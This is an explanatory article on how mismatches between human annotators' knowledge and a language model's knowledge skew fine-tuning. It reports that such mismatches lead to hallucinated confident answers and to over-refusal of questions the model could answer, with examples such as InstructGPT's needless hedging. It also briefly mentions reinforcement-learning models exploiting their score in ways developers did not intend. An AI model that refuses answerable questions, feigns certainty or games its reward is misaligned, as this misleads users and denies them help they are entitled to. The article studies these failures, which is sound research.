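# Knowledge gaps between human annotators and the language models they write demonstrations for

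## Who knows what when a demonstration is written

A large language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Developers first train it to make these predictions on an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. The result, called a base model, has absorbed many facts but only continues text. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of the prompt "What is the capital of France?" An assistant would name Paris, but a base model may continue with "What is the capital of Germany?", extending the prompt into a list of questions.

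Human annotators, paid or volunteer, have traditionally shown base models how to behave as assistants. An annotator reads a prompt and writes the answer a good assistant would give, and the two together form a demonstration. Developers collect thousands of demonstrations and train the base model further on them, a step called supervised fine-tuning or behavior cloning. But the annotator's knowledge differs from the model's, and this mismatch could teach the finished assistant to state facts it does not have or to withhold facts it does have.

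The recipe became standard with *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* by Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and fine-tuned its base model, GPT-3, on about 13,000 prompts with answers the contractors wrote. Some prompts came from customers and others from the contractors. The contractors had to infer what a prompt's writer wanted, and they skipped prompts whose task was very unclear. OpenAI then trained the model further on human rankings of its outputs.

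According to Lambert, human-written sets of as few as 10,000 examples gave the best results soon after the release of ChatGPT, but large synthetic datasets now work best on most tasks. Synthetic data does not remove the problem, because the model that writes the answers also has different knowledge from the model trained on them.

### What the training loss contains

Fine-tuning uses the same objective as the first stage of training. Write x for the prompt, y₁ to y_T for the tokens of the annotator's answer, and θ for the model's adjustable weights. Training lowers the loss

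L(θ) = − Σₜ log p_θ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Developers usually mask the prompt and sum the loss over the answer alone, so the model learns to produce answers but not to predict users' questions. A token the model already gave probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and a token with probability 0.01 adds about 4.6. The correction is also larger for less probable tokens. Each training step raises the score behind the annotator's token in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave that token, and lowers the scores of its rivals.

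This formula depends only on the text and the probabilities the model currently gives it. Suppose three annotators all write "It opened in 1911" about a footbridge. One remembers the plaque, one found the date on a parish website, and one guessed correctly. The three demonstrations are the same string, so they produce the same update.

The loss has no term for whether the model could have given the answer unaided. A low probability is only weak evidence that it could not, because odd wording also makes an answer improbable, and the update pushes the model toward the annotator's text in both cases. If the annotator wrote "I don't know", the correct answer appears nowhere in the demonstration, so no training target would preserve it even if the model knew it.

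Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, describe a factual demonstration as two intertwined signals. It teaches the model how to answer, and it requires the model to produce particular claims. Developers mostly want the first, but they cannot get it from a human answer without the second.

### Four cases

The annotator may or may not know the answer to a given question, and the model may or may not have learned it. The questions below and the village of Aldersby are invented.

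| Question | Annotator | Base model | Written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which planet is closest to the Sun? | Knows | Knows | "Mercury." |
| When did the footbridge at Aldersby open? | Knows, or finds out | Does not know | "It opened in 1911." |
| Which enzyme do statins block? | Does not know | Knows | "I don't know." |
| How many pupils did Aldersby school have in 1923? | Does not know | Does not know | "I don't know", or a guess |

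People who describe fine-tuning as a lesson in format have cases like the planet question in mind. The model already contains the fact, and the demonstration shows it how to present that fact. Two real outputs in Lambert illustrate this. Given "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Llama 3.1 405B Base produces George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida and fragments of web pages. Tülu 3 405B, a model with full post-training, gives the name and the dates of his two terms, then stops.

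The footbridge question is annotator-only, meaning that the annotator can answer it from memory or by search and the model cannot. Training on the answer "1911" can affect the model in two ways. The model may simply memorize the date, which does no harm, or it may become more inclined to answer any similar question with a precise year, whether or not it has one stored. The second effect would produce hallucinations about other bridges, which are fluent but false statements of fact. A model that imitates a better-informed person may therefore copy the person's confidence without having the information behind it. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) call this a common conjecture and test it in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*

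The statin question shows the opposite gap. It is a model-only question, because the base model could have named HMG-CoA reductase and the annotator, who has no medical training, could not. Training on the refusal moves probability from the correct answer to "I don't know". If the habit spreads, the assistant over-refuses, declining questions it could answer correctly. If the annotator instead bluffs and names the wrong enzyme, the update trains the model to contradict a fact it has learned.

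A refusal happens to suit both the annotator and the model on the school question. The annotator was reporting on their own memory and could not see the model's. A guess of "about forty" would be worse than the footbridge answer, because it would train the model to give a number it does not have, and the number is probably wrong.

Letting annotators search changes which case some questions fall into, sometimes for the worse. The statin question improves, because both the annotator and the model can now answer it. But if the county archive has put its school registers online, a harmless refusal about Aldersby school becomes another answer that only the annotator knows. Allowing search can therefore make the written answers more accurate while widening the gap between those answers and what the model knows.

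An annotator can know more than the model about some subjects and less about others. A carpenter who grew up in Aldersby may know more than the model about the footbridge and roof joints, but far less about pharmacology and opera. The same person then contributes both kinds of mismatch, and a team of 40 contributes both across many subjects. An average over the whole dataset could look balanced despite these mismatches, because the excess confidence and the excess refusal occur on different questions.

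A single answer can mix these cases, so Becker and colleagues split each answer into separate claims and classify them one at a time. They leave out claims that the prompt already supplies, so summarizing an attached article depends little on the model's memory. They do count background knowledge that the answer relies on without stating it, such as the three-line form and syllable counts of a haiku. The gap therefore affects much more than trivia questions. Among the customer prompts that Ouyang and colleagues categorized, 12.4 percent were open question answering, while 45.6 percent asked for some piece of writing, which can also contain many factual claims.

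### How to tell what a model knows

All four cases assume that someone can tell what the model knows. Ouyang and colleagues thought it was impossible to determine the model's beliefs because it is "a big black box", so they measured whether its statements were true instead. Later researchers settled on a behavioral test in which they ask the model the same question several times and count the correct answers.

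Gekhman and colleagues test whether a base model knows a fact by asking it the same question many times. A base model does not reliably answer a bare question, so they put four solved questions of the same kind before each question, and they repeat this with ten different sets of four. For each set they take one "greedy" answer, built by choosing the most probable token at every step, and 16 answers sampled with some randomness, which gives 170 answers per question. They call a fact unknown only if all 170 are wrong, and they grade the known facts by how reliably the correct answer appears.

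One of their questions is what kind of work Scott McGrew does, and the correct answer is "journalist". The model's greedy answers were all wrong, including "film director" and "actor", but "journalist" appeared among the random samples. Their rule therefore counts this as a fact the model knows weakly.

Other rules can classify the same model differently. *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) draws ten answers and, in its main setting, counts a question as known only if all ten are correct. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) draws eight, and labels a fact known at 75 percent correct or more, weak at 25 percent or more, and unknown below that. Suppose each try independently has a 30 percent chance of producing "journalist". The rule that requires only one success almost certainly returns "known". The ten-out-of-ten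 rule returns "unknown", because the chance of a perfect run is about six in a million. The eight-sample rule returns "weak" about 73 percent of the time and "unknown" about 26 percent of the time.

The right cut-off depends on its purpose. A single correct answer is decent evidence that the model has some trace of the fact, which matters when the concern is that a demonstration introduces something wholly new. But it is a weak reason to let an assistant answer a user. Cheng and colleagues explicitly treat their threshold as a choice between a cautious and a bold assistant. Raising it makes "I don't know" the target answer for more of the training questions, and the trained model then refuses more often.

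Measurement is also least reliable in the middle of the scale. When Aijaz and colleagues repeated their test with fresh samples from the same model, 98.9 percent of the "unknown" labels stayed the same, but only 59.6 percent of the "weak" ones did. The labels also depend on how answers are graded. In a pilot on 200 English questions, the number of known facts rose from 6 to 30 once they accepted alternative forms of the correct names. There is no more reliable measure to check such labels against, and Gekhman and colleagues call assessing a model's knowledge an open problem. They did find some support for their "unknown" label, since their model answered at most 3.2 percent of those test questions correctly after fine-tuning.

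Whether a fact is known also depends on the model. Aijaz and colleagues tested five open models on 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia, most of them obscure. For pairs of models from different families, they divided the number of facts both models knew by the number that at least one of them knew. This ratio was 0.16 to 0.61, and the same ratio for unknown facts was 0.75 to 0.91. Very obscure facts are thus likely to be missing from any model, while the facts a given model does know are partly specific to it. An annotator's answer can therefore be new to one model and already known to another, and a dataset that suits today's base model may fit its successor differently even if the dataset is unchanged.

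### Reasons for refusing

An assistant may decline to answer for reasons other than not knowing. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of research on abstention, considers separately whether the question has an answer, how confident the model is, and whether answering would conflict with human values. *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024), which classifies the refusals in public fine-tuning datasets, mainly distinguishes what a model should not do, for instance because it would be illegal, from what it cannot do. The second group is broader than ignorance and includes missing skills, inputs such as images that the model cannot process, questions with a faulty premise, and events after the training text ends. From here on, "refusal" means only the "I don't know" kind.

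Safety refusals should be considered separately from knowledge refusals, because someone who declines to give out a private phone number may know it perfectly well. But the two kinds of refusal read alike, and they overlap in the model's internal activations. For *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) wrote 213 matched sets of four prompts, in which each prompt that calls for a refusal has a near-identical twin that calls for an answer. They compared how the models' activations shift from the answerable twin to the refusal. The shifts for the two kinds of refusal pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer of closest agreement, where 1 would mean identical directions. A classifier fitted to safety refusals also identified knowledge refusals with 80 to 86 percent accuracy, but one fitted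 to knowledge refusals identified safety refusals with only 58 to 63 percent accuracy, not far above chance. Training meant to instill one kind of refusal may well affect the other.

However, their knowledge prompts mostly concern people and things that do not exist. Nobody can say how many sparrows were in Aldersby at noon on 3 May 1923, so a refusal is correct for any annotator and any model, and there is no need to test the model's knowledge. If an annotator refuses the statin question because they have never heard of HMG-CoA reductase, the refusal reflects only that person's memory and is wrong for every model that has the answer. An annotator who notices the difference can write "no one recorded this" for the sparrows. One who writes "I don't know" to both questions produces two demonstrations with the same target text, which differ only in their questions.

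## Why imitating someone with different knowledge should distort confidence

In December 2021, the AI researcher Leo Gao argued that behavior cloning makes a model overconfident where its demonstrators know more than it does and underconfident where they know less. His argument starts from the training objective and uses little more than basic probability.

### Guessing what the annotator knew

Let h stand for information that the annotator had and the model lacks, such as the opening date of the footbridge at Aldersby. The annotator's answer y depends on h. The model never sees h, so the best it can do is weigh every value h might have. Leaving the prompt out of the notation, a perfect imitator gives an answer the probability

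P(y) = Σₕ P(y | h) P(h)

Here P(h) is the model's estimate of how likely each value of h is, and P(y | h) is the chance that an annotator who had seen that value would write y. Sampling from this sum is the same as drawing one value of h at random according to P(h), then answering as an annotator who had seen it would.

Suppose a model considers 50 opening years equally likely for a building, and it imitates annotators who know the date and simply state it. The model will pick one of the 50 years and write "It opened in 1923" as confidently as they would, but it will be right only 2 percent of the time. The informed annotators never wrote "I'm not sure", so a model that imitates them faithfully won't write it either.

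Gao was thinking largely of models that can ask questions before they act. A person with good common sense seldom needs to ask about everyday matters. A model with less common sense should ask more often, but behavior cloning trains it to ask only as often as the person does and guess the rest. Developers could in principle write everything the annotator knows into the prompt, but Gao thought this impractical because people rely on so much unstated background knowledge. If the developers forget something, the model guesses without warning them.

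The argument also applies when the person and the model have the same information but differ in reasoning ability. In a task where using a calculator carries a small penalty, a person who is good at mental arithmetic uses it only for hard sums. A model that copies this person will use the calculator too seldom if it is worse at arithmetic than the person, and too often if it is better. Here h is the result of a calculation that one of them can do and the other cannot.

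When the model knows more than the annotator, the best imitation ignores the extra knowledge, because the annotator's answer cannot depend on it. A model that can name the enzyme statins block will still refuse to answer as often as the people it copies. Gao considered this gap generally less dangerous than the one where the model knows less. A model that takes actions may waste effort collecting information and then discard it to reach a decision as poor as the person's, and developers who watch it may underestimate what it knows. For an assistant that answers questions, Gao's ranking seems right in most cases, since a user can see a refusal and look elsewhere but can't tell an invented date from a real one just by reading it.

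### Where the false certainty enters

If a model gives each of 50 years a 2 percent probability and then writes "It opened in 1923," its probabilities correctly represent its ignorance. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (Hossain, Kousar and Tourni, 2026) proves a general version of this point for self-distillation, in which one model acts as both teacher and student. The teacher is given extra material, usually a worked solution, and the student learns to match the teacher's next-token probabilities without it. Under the paper's loss, the best student reproduces the teacher's predictions averaged over the hidden material. This student is at least as uncertain as the teacher is on average, and some loss remains that training cannot remove.

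Supervised fine-tuning has the same optimum. For the footbridge, the annotator knows the year, while the imitator's loss on it cannot fall below log 50, or about 3.9. The model expresses false certainty when it samples one of the 50 possible years and puts it into a sentence that only an informed person would write. A user who asks once sees a plain statement, with no sign that asking ten times would produce several different years.

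Confidence that the model states outright can be distorted more directly. If an annotator who looked up the date adds "I'm 95 percent sure", the imitator learns to write 95 percent beside a guess that is right 2 percent of the time. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, prove that if the extra material raises the teacher's success rate, that rate is too high a target for the student's confidence. They also argue that self-distillation can sharpen the student's underlying probabilities. This seems to contradict Hossain and colleagues, but the two papers analyze different losses. The loss in Hossain and colleagues penalizes the student for giving low probability to what the teacher might write, which makes it spread probability over more answers. Zhang and colleagues study a loss that penalizes the student for writing what the teacher rates as improbable, which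 can narrow its range of answers. Ordinary fine-tuning on human demonstrations uses the first kind of loss, so the sharpening argument does not apply to it.

A guess can also mislead the model that made it. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. An imitator who does not know picks either box with probability one half, as Gao's formula implies. Suppose it picks box 1 and then predicts what is inside. In all its training data, whoever opened box 1 found the prize, so it predicts the prize with certainty. The correct probability is still one half, but the imitator has treated its own random choice as evidence from someone who knew where the prize was.

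A language model can make the same error, because each token it writes becomes part of the text from which it predicts the next one. After writing "1923", the model continues as if an informed person had written it, and may add that the bridge is younger than the village school. To avoid this, Ortega and colleagues propose that the model treat its own output as an intervention, meaning an action that reveals nothing about the hidden fact. They simulated a choice among five slot machines in which an expert usually played the best one. An imitator that took its own past choices as evidence settled on a wrong machine in two of three sample runs. An imitator that treated them as interventions ended up mostly playing the best machine in all three.

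The correction stops a guess from becoming a false belief, but the first choice is still a guess. In the slot-machine problem, guessing does little harm because trying a machine and watching the payout is a sensible way to learn. But a user who asks for one date gives the model no such feedback.

Ortega and colleagues also conclude that recorded demonstrations cannot, in general, teach this correction without further assumptions about what the expert knew. The model needs to learn what the expert would do after the model's own mistake, but the recordings contain only what happened after the expert's choices. Swamy (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, shows that imitators trained on their own attempts are better able to recover, provided later observations gradually reveal the hidden information. Ortega and colleagues add that the effect is small when the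 input already contains enough clues, which an article attached to the prompt may supply but a bare question about a footbridge does not.

### A function that reads out stored facts

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made the argument more concrete in a lecture at Berkeley in April 2023 (from about minute 9 to minute 19 of the UC Berkeley EECS recording). According to the technology news site The Decoder, he described a language model as containing a kind of knowledge graph, a network of linked facts, and fine-tuning as teaching a function that operates on this graph and puts the result into words.

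Schulman's examples were questions about films. If the graph already records that Star Wars is science fiction, training on the question "What is the genre of Star Wars?" teaches the function to output a stored fact. If the graph has no entry for the spin-off film about Han Solo, training on the correct answer, *Solo*, teaches the function to produce a title when the lookup finds nothing. The same function handles every later question, so it will also produce titles for other films missing from the graph. If the fact is in the graph but the demonstration does not use it, the function learns to withhold stored facts. The Decoder describes this as training on "incorrect answers", and an annotator's "I don't know" fits that description well because it teaches the function to ignore what it has found.

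Yoav Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, restated the argument that month and limited it to requests that draw on the model's own knowledge, such as a question about the causes of flu. He excluded summaries, where the text supplies the facts, and stories, where invention is welcome. Goldberg added that a model gains little from memorizing an answer it didn't know, since developers want it to handle questions outside the training set, and that a model that generalizes from such an answer learns to make things up.

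Schulman and Goldberg both applied the argument to models trained on another model's answers. Schulman predicted that a smaller model trained on ChatGPT's output would learn to hallucinate more. Goldberg expected the smaller model to hallucinate and also to copy refusals to questions it could have answered.

Goldberg wrote that the argument "provably holds", but the note contains no proof, and the conclusion depends on what the model generalizes. Commenters objected that fine-tuning usually adjusts all of a model's weights, so it may add *Solo* to the graph rather than teach the function to give answers the graph doesn't support. This objection is stronger against Schulman's picture, which separates stored facts from the function that reads them, than against Gao's, which does not depend on how the model stores facts. But it mostly applies to questions in the training set. As another commenter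 pointed out, a model that learns the populations of some countries from fine-tuning still doesn't know the populations of the others, though its training examples answer such questions with a number. Some researchers instead propose that new facts cause hallucinations because learning them interferes with what the model already knows.

### An illustration with 1,000 questions

The size of the two errors depends on how much the annotators' knowledge overlaps with the model's. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 questions, the annotators and the model both know the answers to 500, only the annotators know another 200, only the model knows another 100, and neither knows the remaining 200. The annotators answer every question they can and refuse to answer the other 300.

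Now suppose that the model imitates the annotators perfectly and can detect whether it knows an answer. The annotators refused 100 of the 600 questions it knows, so it refuses 17 percent of such questions. They answered 200 of the 400 it does not know, so it answers half of those, and nearly all of these answers are made up. It refuses 30 percent of questions overall, as the annotators did, but about 200 of its 700 answers are wrong, whereas all of theirs were correct.

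If the annotators can search the web and find 90 percent of the answers they lacked, they refuse only 10 of the questions the model knows and 20 of those it does not. Over-refusal almost disappears, but the model now answers 95 percent of the questions it does not know.

The results are worse if the model cannot tell what it knows and nothing else about a question helps it predict a refusal. It then refuses 30 percent of all questions, or 3 percent with search.

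| Model senses its knowledge? | Annotators search? | Refuses, of 600 it knows | Answers, of 400 it does not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 100 (17%) | 200 (50%) |
| Yes | Yes | 10 (1.7%) | 380 (95%) |
| No | No | 180 (30%) | 280 (70%) |
| No | Yes | 18 (3%) | 388 (97%) |

These figures apply when the model samples its answers. If it always takes the most probable next token, the shares can shift in either direction. An assistant that should refuse 5 percent of unfamiliar questions may refuse none if, each time, some opening word of an answer is more probable than the first word of a refusal. But answers can open in many ways, while refusals tend to open alike, so the first word of a refusal can be the most probable even when refusals are less likely than answers overall.

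### How well the assumptions hold

The more accurately a model can detect whether it has the knowledge to answer a question, the fewer errors of both kinds it makes. Schulman thought that models could estimate this, at least for simple questions. In the example without search, a signal that is right 80 percent of the time would still lead the model to refuse about 25 percent of the questions it has the knowledge to answer and to answer about 63 percent of the rest.

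A model's stated confidence may also fail to reflect a useful signal in its internal activations. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) compares a model's stated confidence with the estimate of a probe, a small classifier that reads those activations. On trivia questions where the stated confidence was well above the probe's estimate, the two differed by an average of 0.575 on a scale from 0 to 1. Training a student model on the original model's stated confidence left the gap about as wide, at 0.588. Students trained on other confidence labels followed those labels, including on subjects outside the training data. If human labels have the same effect, a model could have a fair estimate of its own knowledge and still express the confidence of its annotators.

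The overlap is even less certain. The sizes of the four groups of questions above are guesses, and measuring them would require asking the annotators and the model the same questions. The balance also shifts as models learn more. If a later model knew 900 of the 1,000 answers, including 650 of the 700 that the annotators know, then without search it would refuse 250 questions it could answer and invent answers to only 50. Hossain and colleagues found something similar in mathematics when they compared two sizes of model. They cut off failed attempts partway and let the model continue, with or without the reference solution. Seeing the solution raised the success rate by 40 percentage points for a model with 1.7 billion weights, but by only 17 points for one with 4 billion.

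Self-distillation can isolate the effect of unequal information, because teacher and student are the same model. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, gave a model 100 mathematics problems that it usually failed. When it worked alone, its answers contained an average of 182.5 words such as "wait", "perhaps" and "maybe". When it was given the full solution, the average fell to 8.8. The answers were also much shorter, but the rate of these words still fell by about two-thirds, from 14 to 5 per thousand tokens.

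They then trained the model on 800 correct answers that it had written while it could see the solution. Its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, fell from 54.8 to 20.2 percent. Training on 800 correct answers written without the solution left its score at 51.0 percent. This is close to Gao's calculator case, since a worked solution contains only what the problem already implies. The model learned to write as if it already knew the solution. However, the shorter answers may account for some of the lost accuracy, and the experiment did not measure false statements of fact.

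The results on stated confidence are more mixed. Zhang and colleagues trained two models by self-distillation, using two methods and two kinds of task. Average confidence rose in all eight comparisons, and the teacher's certainty may well have passed to the student. The researchers describe the rise as worsening overconfidence, but accuracy rose more, so the gap between confidence and accuracy narrowed in all eight. On science questions, one model's average confidence went from 90 to 97 percent while its accuracy went from 31 to 49 percent.

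Removing the information gap should remove the effect, and two studies support this. *DAPD* (2026) gave both sides of the comparison a full solution, which reduced the unsupported confidence and preserved performance. Zhang and colleagues kept the reasoning targets but replaced the confidence target with the student's own success rate over several attempts. On tool-use tasks, this reduced one model's average calibration error from 0.30 to 0.13 without lowering its accuracy.

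But extra information is not always harmful. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of self-distillation, reports that the same information harmed models trained to reason at length and helped models trained only to follow instructions. All these teachers were also models that had been given a solution, whereas a human annotator's background knowledge is broader and much harder to list.

### What reinforcement learning could correct

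In reinforcement learning, a model writes its own answers and learns from a score. Gao argued that this rewards calibration, because a model that is consistently too bold or too timid will score lower than one that judges its knowledge correctly. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a refusal 0, and a wrong answer loses c points. If the model has probability p of being right, answering beats refusing when

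p > c / (1 + c)

If the penalty c for a wrong answer is 1, the model should answer when it is more than 50 percent sure, and if c is 3, when it is more than 75 percent sure. These thresholds no longer depend on what the annotator knows. The reward has to penalize errors, because otherwise the best policy is always to guess. Goldberg, who suggested a scale of this kind, warned that it was not easy to get right.

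In Zhang and colleagues' comparisons, calibration depended on how training scored confidence. One model's calibration error on tool-use tasks was 0.32 before training. A standard method that does not explicitly reward calibration lowered it to 0.30, while a method that also penalized misjudged confidence lowered it to 0.18. Across two models and two kinds of task, the second method always produced better calibration than the standard one, but its accuracy was 4 to 9 percentage points lower.

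Gao also noted that a model trained with reinforcement learning may find ways to earn a high score that its developers did not intend. Developers usually start with imitation and add reinforcement learning afterwards, so the result can have the faults of either method, both, or neither. They also tend to penalize the model for moving far from its imitation-trained starting point. This limits exploitation of the score, but it penalizes corrections to the model's confidence as much as any other change. Gao hoped for a penalty that would be small for corrections to confidence and large for other changes.

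The model also has to produce a refusal before a score can reinforce it, so Goldberg suggested first teaching it to say "I don't know" through supervised fine-tuning. Schulman similarly said that demonstrations can show the model how to express doubt and reinforcement learning can teach it when to do so. Yet the scores OpenAI used at the time came from people's rankings of answers. Rankings do not show how much worse one answer is than another, and Schulman acknowledged that people tend to approve of what sounds convincing. An annotator who cannot check a claim may reward a made-up answer that sounds confident, so unequal knowledge can distort the scores as well as the demonstrations.

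One of Goldberg's readers pointed to an apparent counterexample. In Ouyang and colleagues' results for InstructGPT, the models with only supervised fine-tuning hallucinated less than both the base model and the models that also had reinforcement learning. But Ouyang and colleagues measured hallucination on tasks where the answer should come from text in the prompt, which Goldberg's argument doesn't cover. Their result does show that reinforcement learning from human preferences need not make a model more truthful. It doesn't show how supervised fine-tuning affects answers that the model must give from memory.

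## What annotators look up, and what they do when they do not know

What annotators do in practice depends heavily on their instructions, whereas the illustration with 1,000 questions assumed that they answer every question they can and refuse the rest. Some projects expect annotators to search, others restrict searching, and a few pass the search results on to the model. Annotators may also be able to skip a question, in which case nobody writes "I don't know".

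### WebGPT: a browser for both sides

One way to close the gap is to show the model whatever the annotator looks up. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) did this with a simple web browser that both people and a version of GPT-3 could use. John Schulman, who later gave the Berkeley lecture, helped lead the project.

The team collected 6,209 demonstrations from contractors, who usually had a university degree and spent about 15 minutes on each one. About 92 percent of the questions came from ELI5, a dataset drawn from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The contractors could search Bing, follow links, scroll, find words on a page and quote passages. The model received the same page as text, along with the question and a summary of its past actions, and had to produce the next command. Each demonstration was therefore a series of smaller ones, each pairing a prompt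 that held roughly what the contractor could see with the action the contractor took next as the target.

After browsing, the contractor wrote the answer. The prompt for this step contained the question and every passage the contractor had quoted, with the title and domain of its page. If a contractor had quoted the opening date of the Aldersby footbridge from a parish website, "1911" would already be in the prompt when the model was trained to write it. The prompt therefore contained most of what Gao calls the hidden information h.

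Contractors could still use information that the model lacked. They could remember a page without quoting it, whereas the model was given only the current page, its summary and the saved quotes. When comparing answers, they also accepted common knowledge without a reference, though a particular model may lack that knowledge. Their search queries could also depend on what they already knew. Someone who knew the date might type "Aldersby footbridge 1911", and the model would learn to search for a year it had no way of choosing.

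The browser also had a command for ending without an answer, but its two versions were for nonsensical and controversial questions, and neither was for a sensible question on which the search had found nothing. The answering step began only if there was at least one quote, so a fruitless search did not naturally lead to a written "I don't know" either.

### The 49 percent comparison

Nakano and colleagues tested their models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that some people answer falsely because of a common misconception. GPT-3, when given a prompt that encouraged caution, replied "I have no comment" to 49 percent of the questions, while WebGPT almost always tried to answer. Such demonstrations may have made WebGPT less likely to refuse, but the two systems also differed in many other ways.

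| | GPT-3 with the cautious prompt | WebGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Told to say "I have no comment" when unsure | Yes | No |
| Can search the web | No | Yes |
| Fine-tuned on the demonstrations | No | Yes |
| Picks the best of 64 attempts | No | Yes |
| Who or what scored the answers | An automatic scorer | People |

The first difference alone could explain much of the result. Ouyang and colleagues used a prompt of this kind with their own models, and they describe it as an instruction to give that reply when uncertain. GPT-3 may therefore have refused only because it was following the prompt. WebGPT could also look for an answer, so it may have attempted more questions just because it had found something to write.

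How WebGPT chose among its 64 attempts also matters. It used a reward model, which is trained to predict which of two answers people prefer. The contractors who supplied those preferences gave high priority to whether an answer addressed the core question, so an evasive attempt would tend to lose to one that answered. The difference in scoring affects comparisons of truthfulness but cannot explain why one system refused so much more often.

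To isolate the effect of the demonstrations, someone would need to train two copies of the model with the same browser and prompt, one on demonstrations that include honest reports of failed searches and one on demonstrations that leave them out. Nakano and colleagues had a different purpose and did not run that experiment.

WebGPT's readiness to answer did not make it less truthful overall. The largest model's answers were true 75 percent of the time, and every WebGPT model was truthful more often than every GPT-3 model Nakano and colleagues tested. However, WebGPT sometimes quoted unreliable sources. In one example they give, it was asked whether someone who dreams of doing something and makes a wish will succeed, and it replied that the power of thought can make a wish come true.

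### Correcting the model's own draft

*LaMDA* (2022) describes a Google dialogue model of the same name. Crowdworkers chatted with the model or read earlier conversations, looking for replies with claims that went beyond common sense. They researched each claim with a search system, a calculator and a translator, through the same interface the finished model would use, and then rewrote the reply.

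The training text included the annotators' search queries and the results. In one example, the model's draft reply gives the tennis player Rafael Nadal's age as 31. The model learns to follow this draft with a search for his age and, once given the result, 35, to write the corrected sentence. The developers collected about 40,000 turns of conversation for this training. Because the annotators started from the model's drafts, they probably introduced fewer facts of their own than they would have if writing from scratch.

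If three crowdworkers all knew a claim to be true, the developers treated it as common knowledge that needed no search. This uses people's knowledge as a stand-in for the model's. That is probably reasonable for famous facts, since models tend to know them too, but it does not test whether the model knows a particular fact.

When a search failed, the finished model also usually changed its claim rather than refusing, at least in the example the developers chose. Its draft said that the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne had inspired the painter Miró. Two searches found no support for this, so the model replaced the claim with a sourced statement about her earlier practice of Japanese flower arrangement. This works well in casual conversation, but a user who had specifically asked whether Gascoigne inspired Miró would still need an answer.

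### When the search results stay with the annotator

*OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023) describes a project in which volunteers wrote both sides of a conversation. The organizers asked them to present only information that credible sources had verified, so a careful volunteer often had to look things up. But the model trained only on the conversations, not on the sources the volunteers had consulted.

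Other instructions probably increased the number of such facts. The organizers encouraged prompts that required specialized knowledge or that people might otherwise take to a search engine or a specialist. The website also showed a progress bar under the reply box to encourage longer messages, which usually contain more claims. However, when Becker and colleagues tested some of these claims, they found that a small open model knew about four-fifths of them.

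For *ClimateGPT* (2024), a project on models for climate questions, 99 annotators cited their sources in the text of their answers. This is a partial remedy. Citations help readers check claims, but unless the prompt also contains the source, the model has to produce both the fact and the reference from memory, and it may learn to invent both.

Databricks (2023), a software company, instead restricted searching when thousands of its employees wrote Dolly, a dataset of about 15,000 prompts with answers. According to the dataset's page, as quoted by Search Engine Journal, the employees could use Wikipedia for certain categories of task but no other website. Answers written under this rule should contain fewer facts that the writer has just looked up. The rule should also leave writers with more questions they cannot answer, but Dolly's contributors wrote their own prompts and probably seldom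 chose such questions.

It is harder to tell what InstructGPT's contractors looked up. The instructions that Ouyang and colleagues published were for rating answers rather than writing them, and they contain no rule about searching. Contractors also wrote 11,295 of the 12,725 prompts in the training set. The median answer to these prompts was 18 tokens long, which leaves little room for obscure facts. The median for customers' prompts was 39 tokens.

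### What annotators should write when unsure

While collecting their training data, Ouyang and colleagues told contractors to prioritize helpfulness to the user over truthfulness, but they reversed this order for the final evaluation. If contractors put helpfulness first when writing demonstrations, those who were unsure of an answer had a reason to attempt one anyway.

OpenAssistant's organizers gave more specific advice. They told volunteers not to "dodge a question" unless answering would break another rule, and to warn the user about any unverified information. An unsure volunteer could therefore give a tentative answer, such as "It may have opened in 1911, but I could not confirm this." But the warning depends on what the volunteer managed to verify, regardless of what the model has learned.

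One of their rules did account for the assistant's limits. Volunteers were not to supply information that the assistant could not access, such as the current weather. This rule is easy to apply to live information, which no model can have learned in training, but much harder to apply to the footbridge, because the volunteer cannot tell whether the model learned the date.

The organizers' order for ranking replies placed an admission of ignorance below a correct answer and above an incorrect one. Goldberg's suggested scoring scheme has the same order but adds a set penalty for a wrong answer.

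Rewarding caution can also make a model hedge too much. Ouyang and colleagues told their raters to reward "epistemic humility", meaning honesty about the limits of one's knowledge, and suspected that this partly explained why InstructGPT hedged on simple questions. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT answered that there was no way to predict the result accurately. Plain GPT-3 answered the same question by saying that a pumpkin is a strong magnet. InstructGPT's answer looks like over-refusal, though it is unclear what the underlying model knew.

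### Skipping a question

Skipping a question has a different effect from writing a refusal because it leaves no demonstration. If the annotators in the earlier illustration skip the 300 questions they cannot answer, the training set contains 700 answers and no refusals, so a perfect imitator never refuses. Over-refusal disappears, but the model answers all 400 questions it does not know, compared with 200 when the annotators wrote refusals. Skipping therefore encourages the model to answer questions it does not know, as searching does. A real model might still refuse occasionally because of other text it has seen.

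OpenAssistant's volunteers could skip a request to write a reply. If more than 25 people skipped the same request, the system halted that conversation. A question that many volunteers couldn't answer could drop out before anyone wrote "I don't know". Ouyang and colleagues generally told their contractors to skip evaluations that required expertise they lacked. This rule should make ratings more accurate, but rating is a different task from writing demonstrations.

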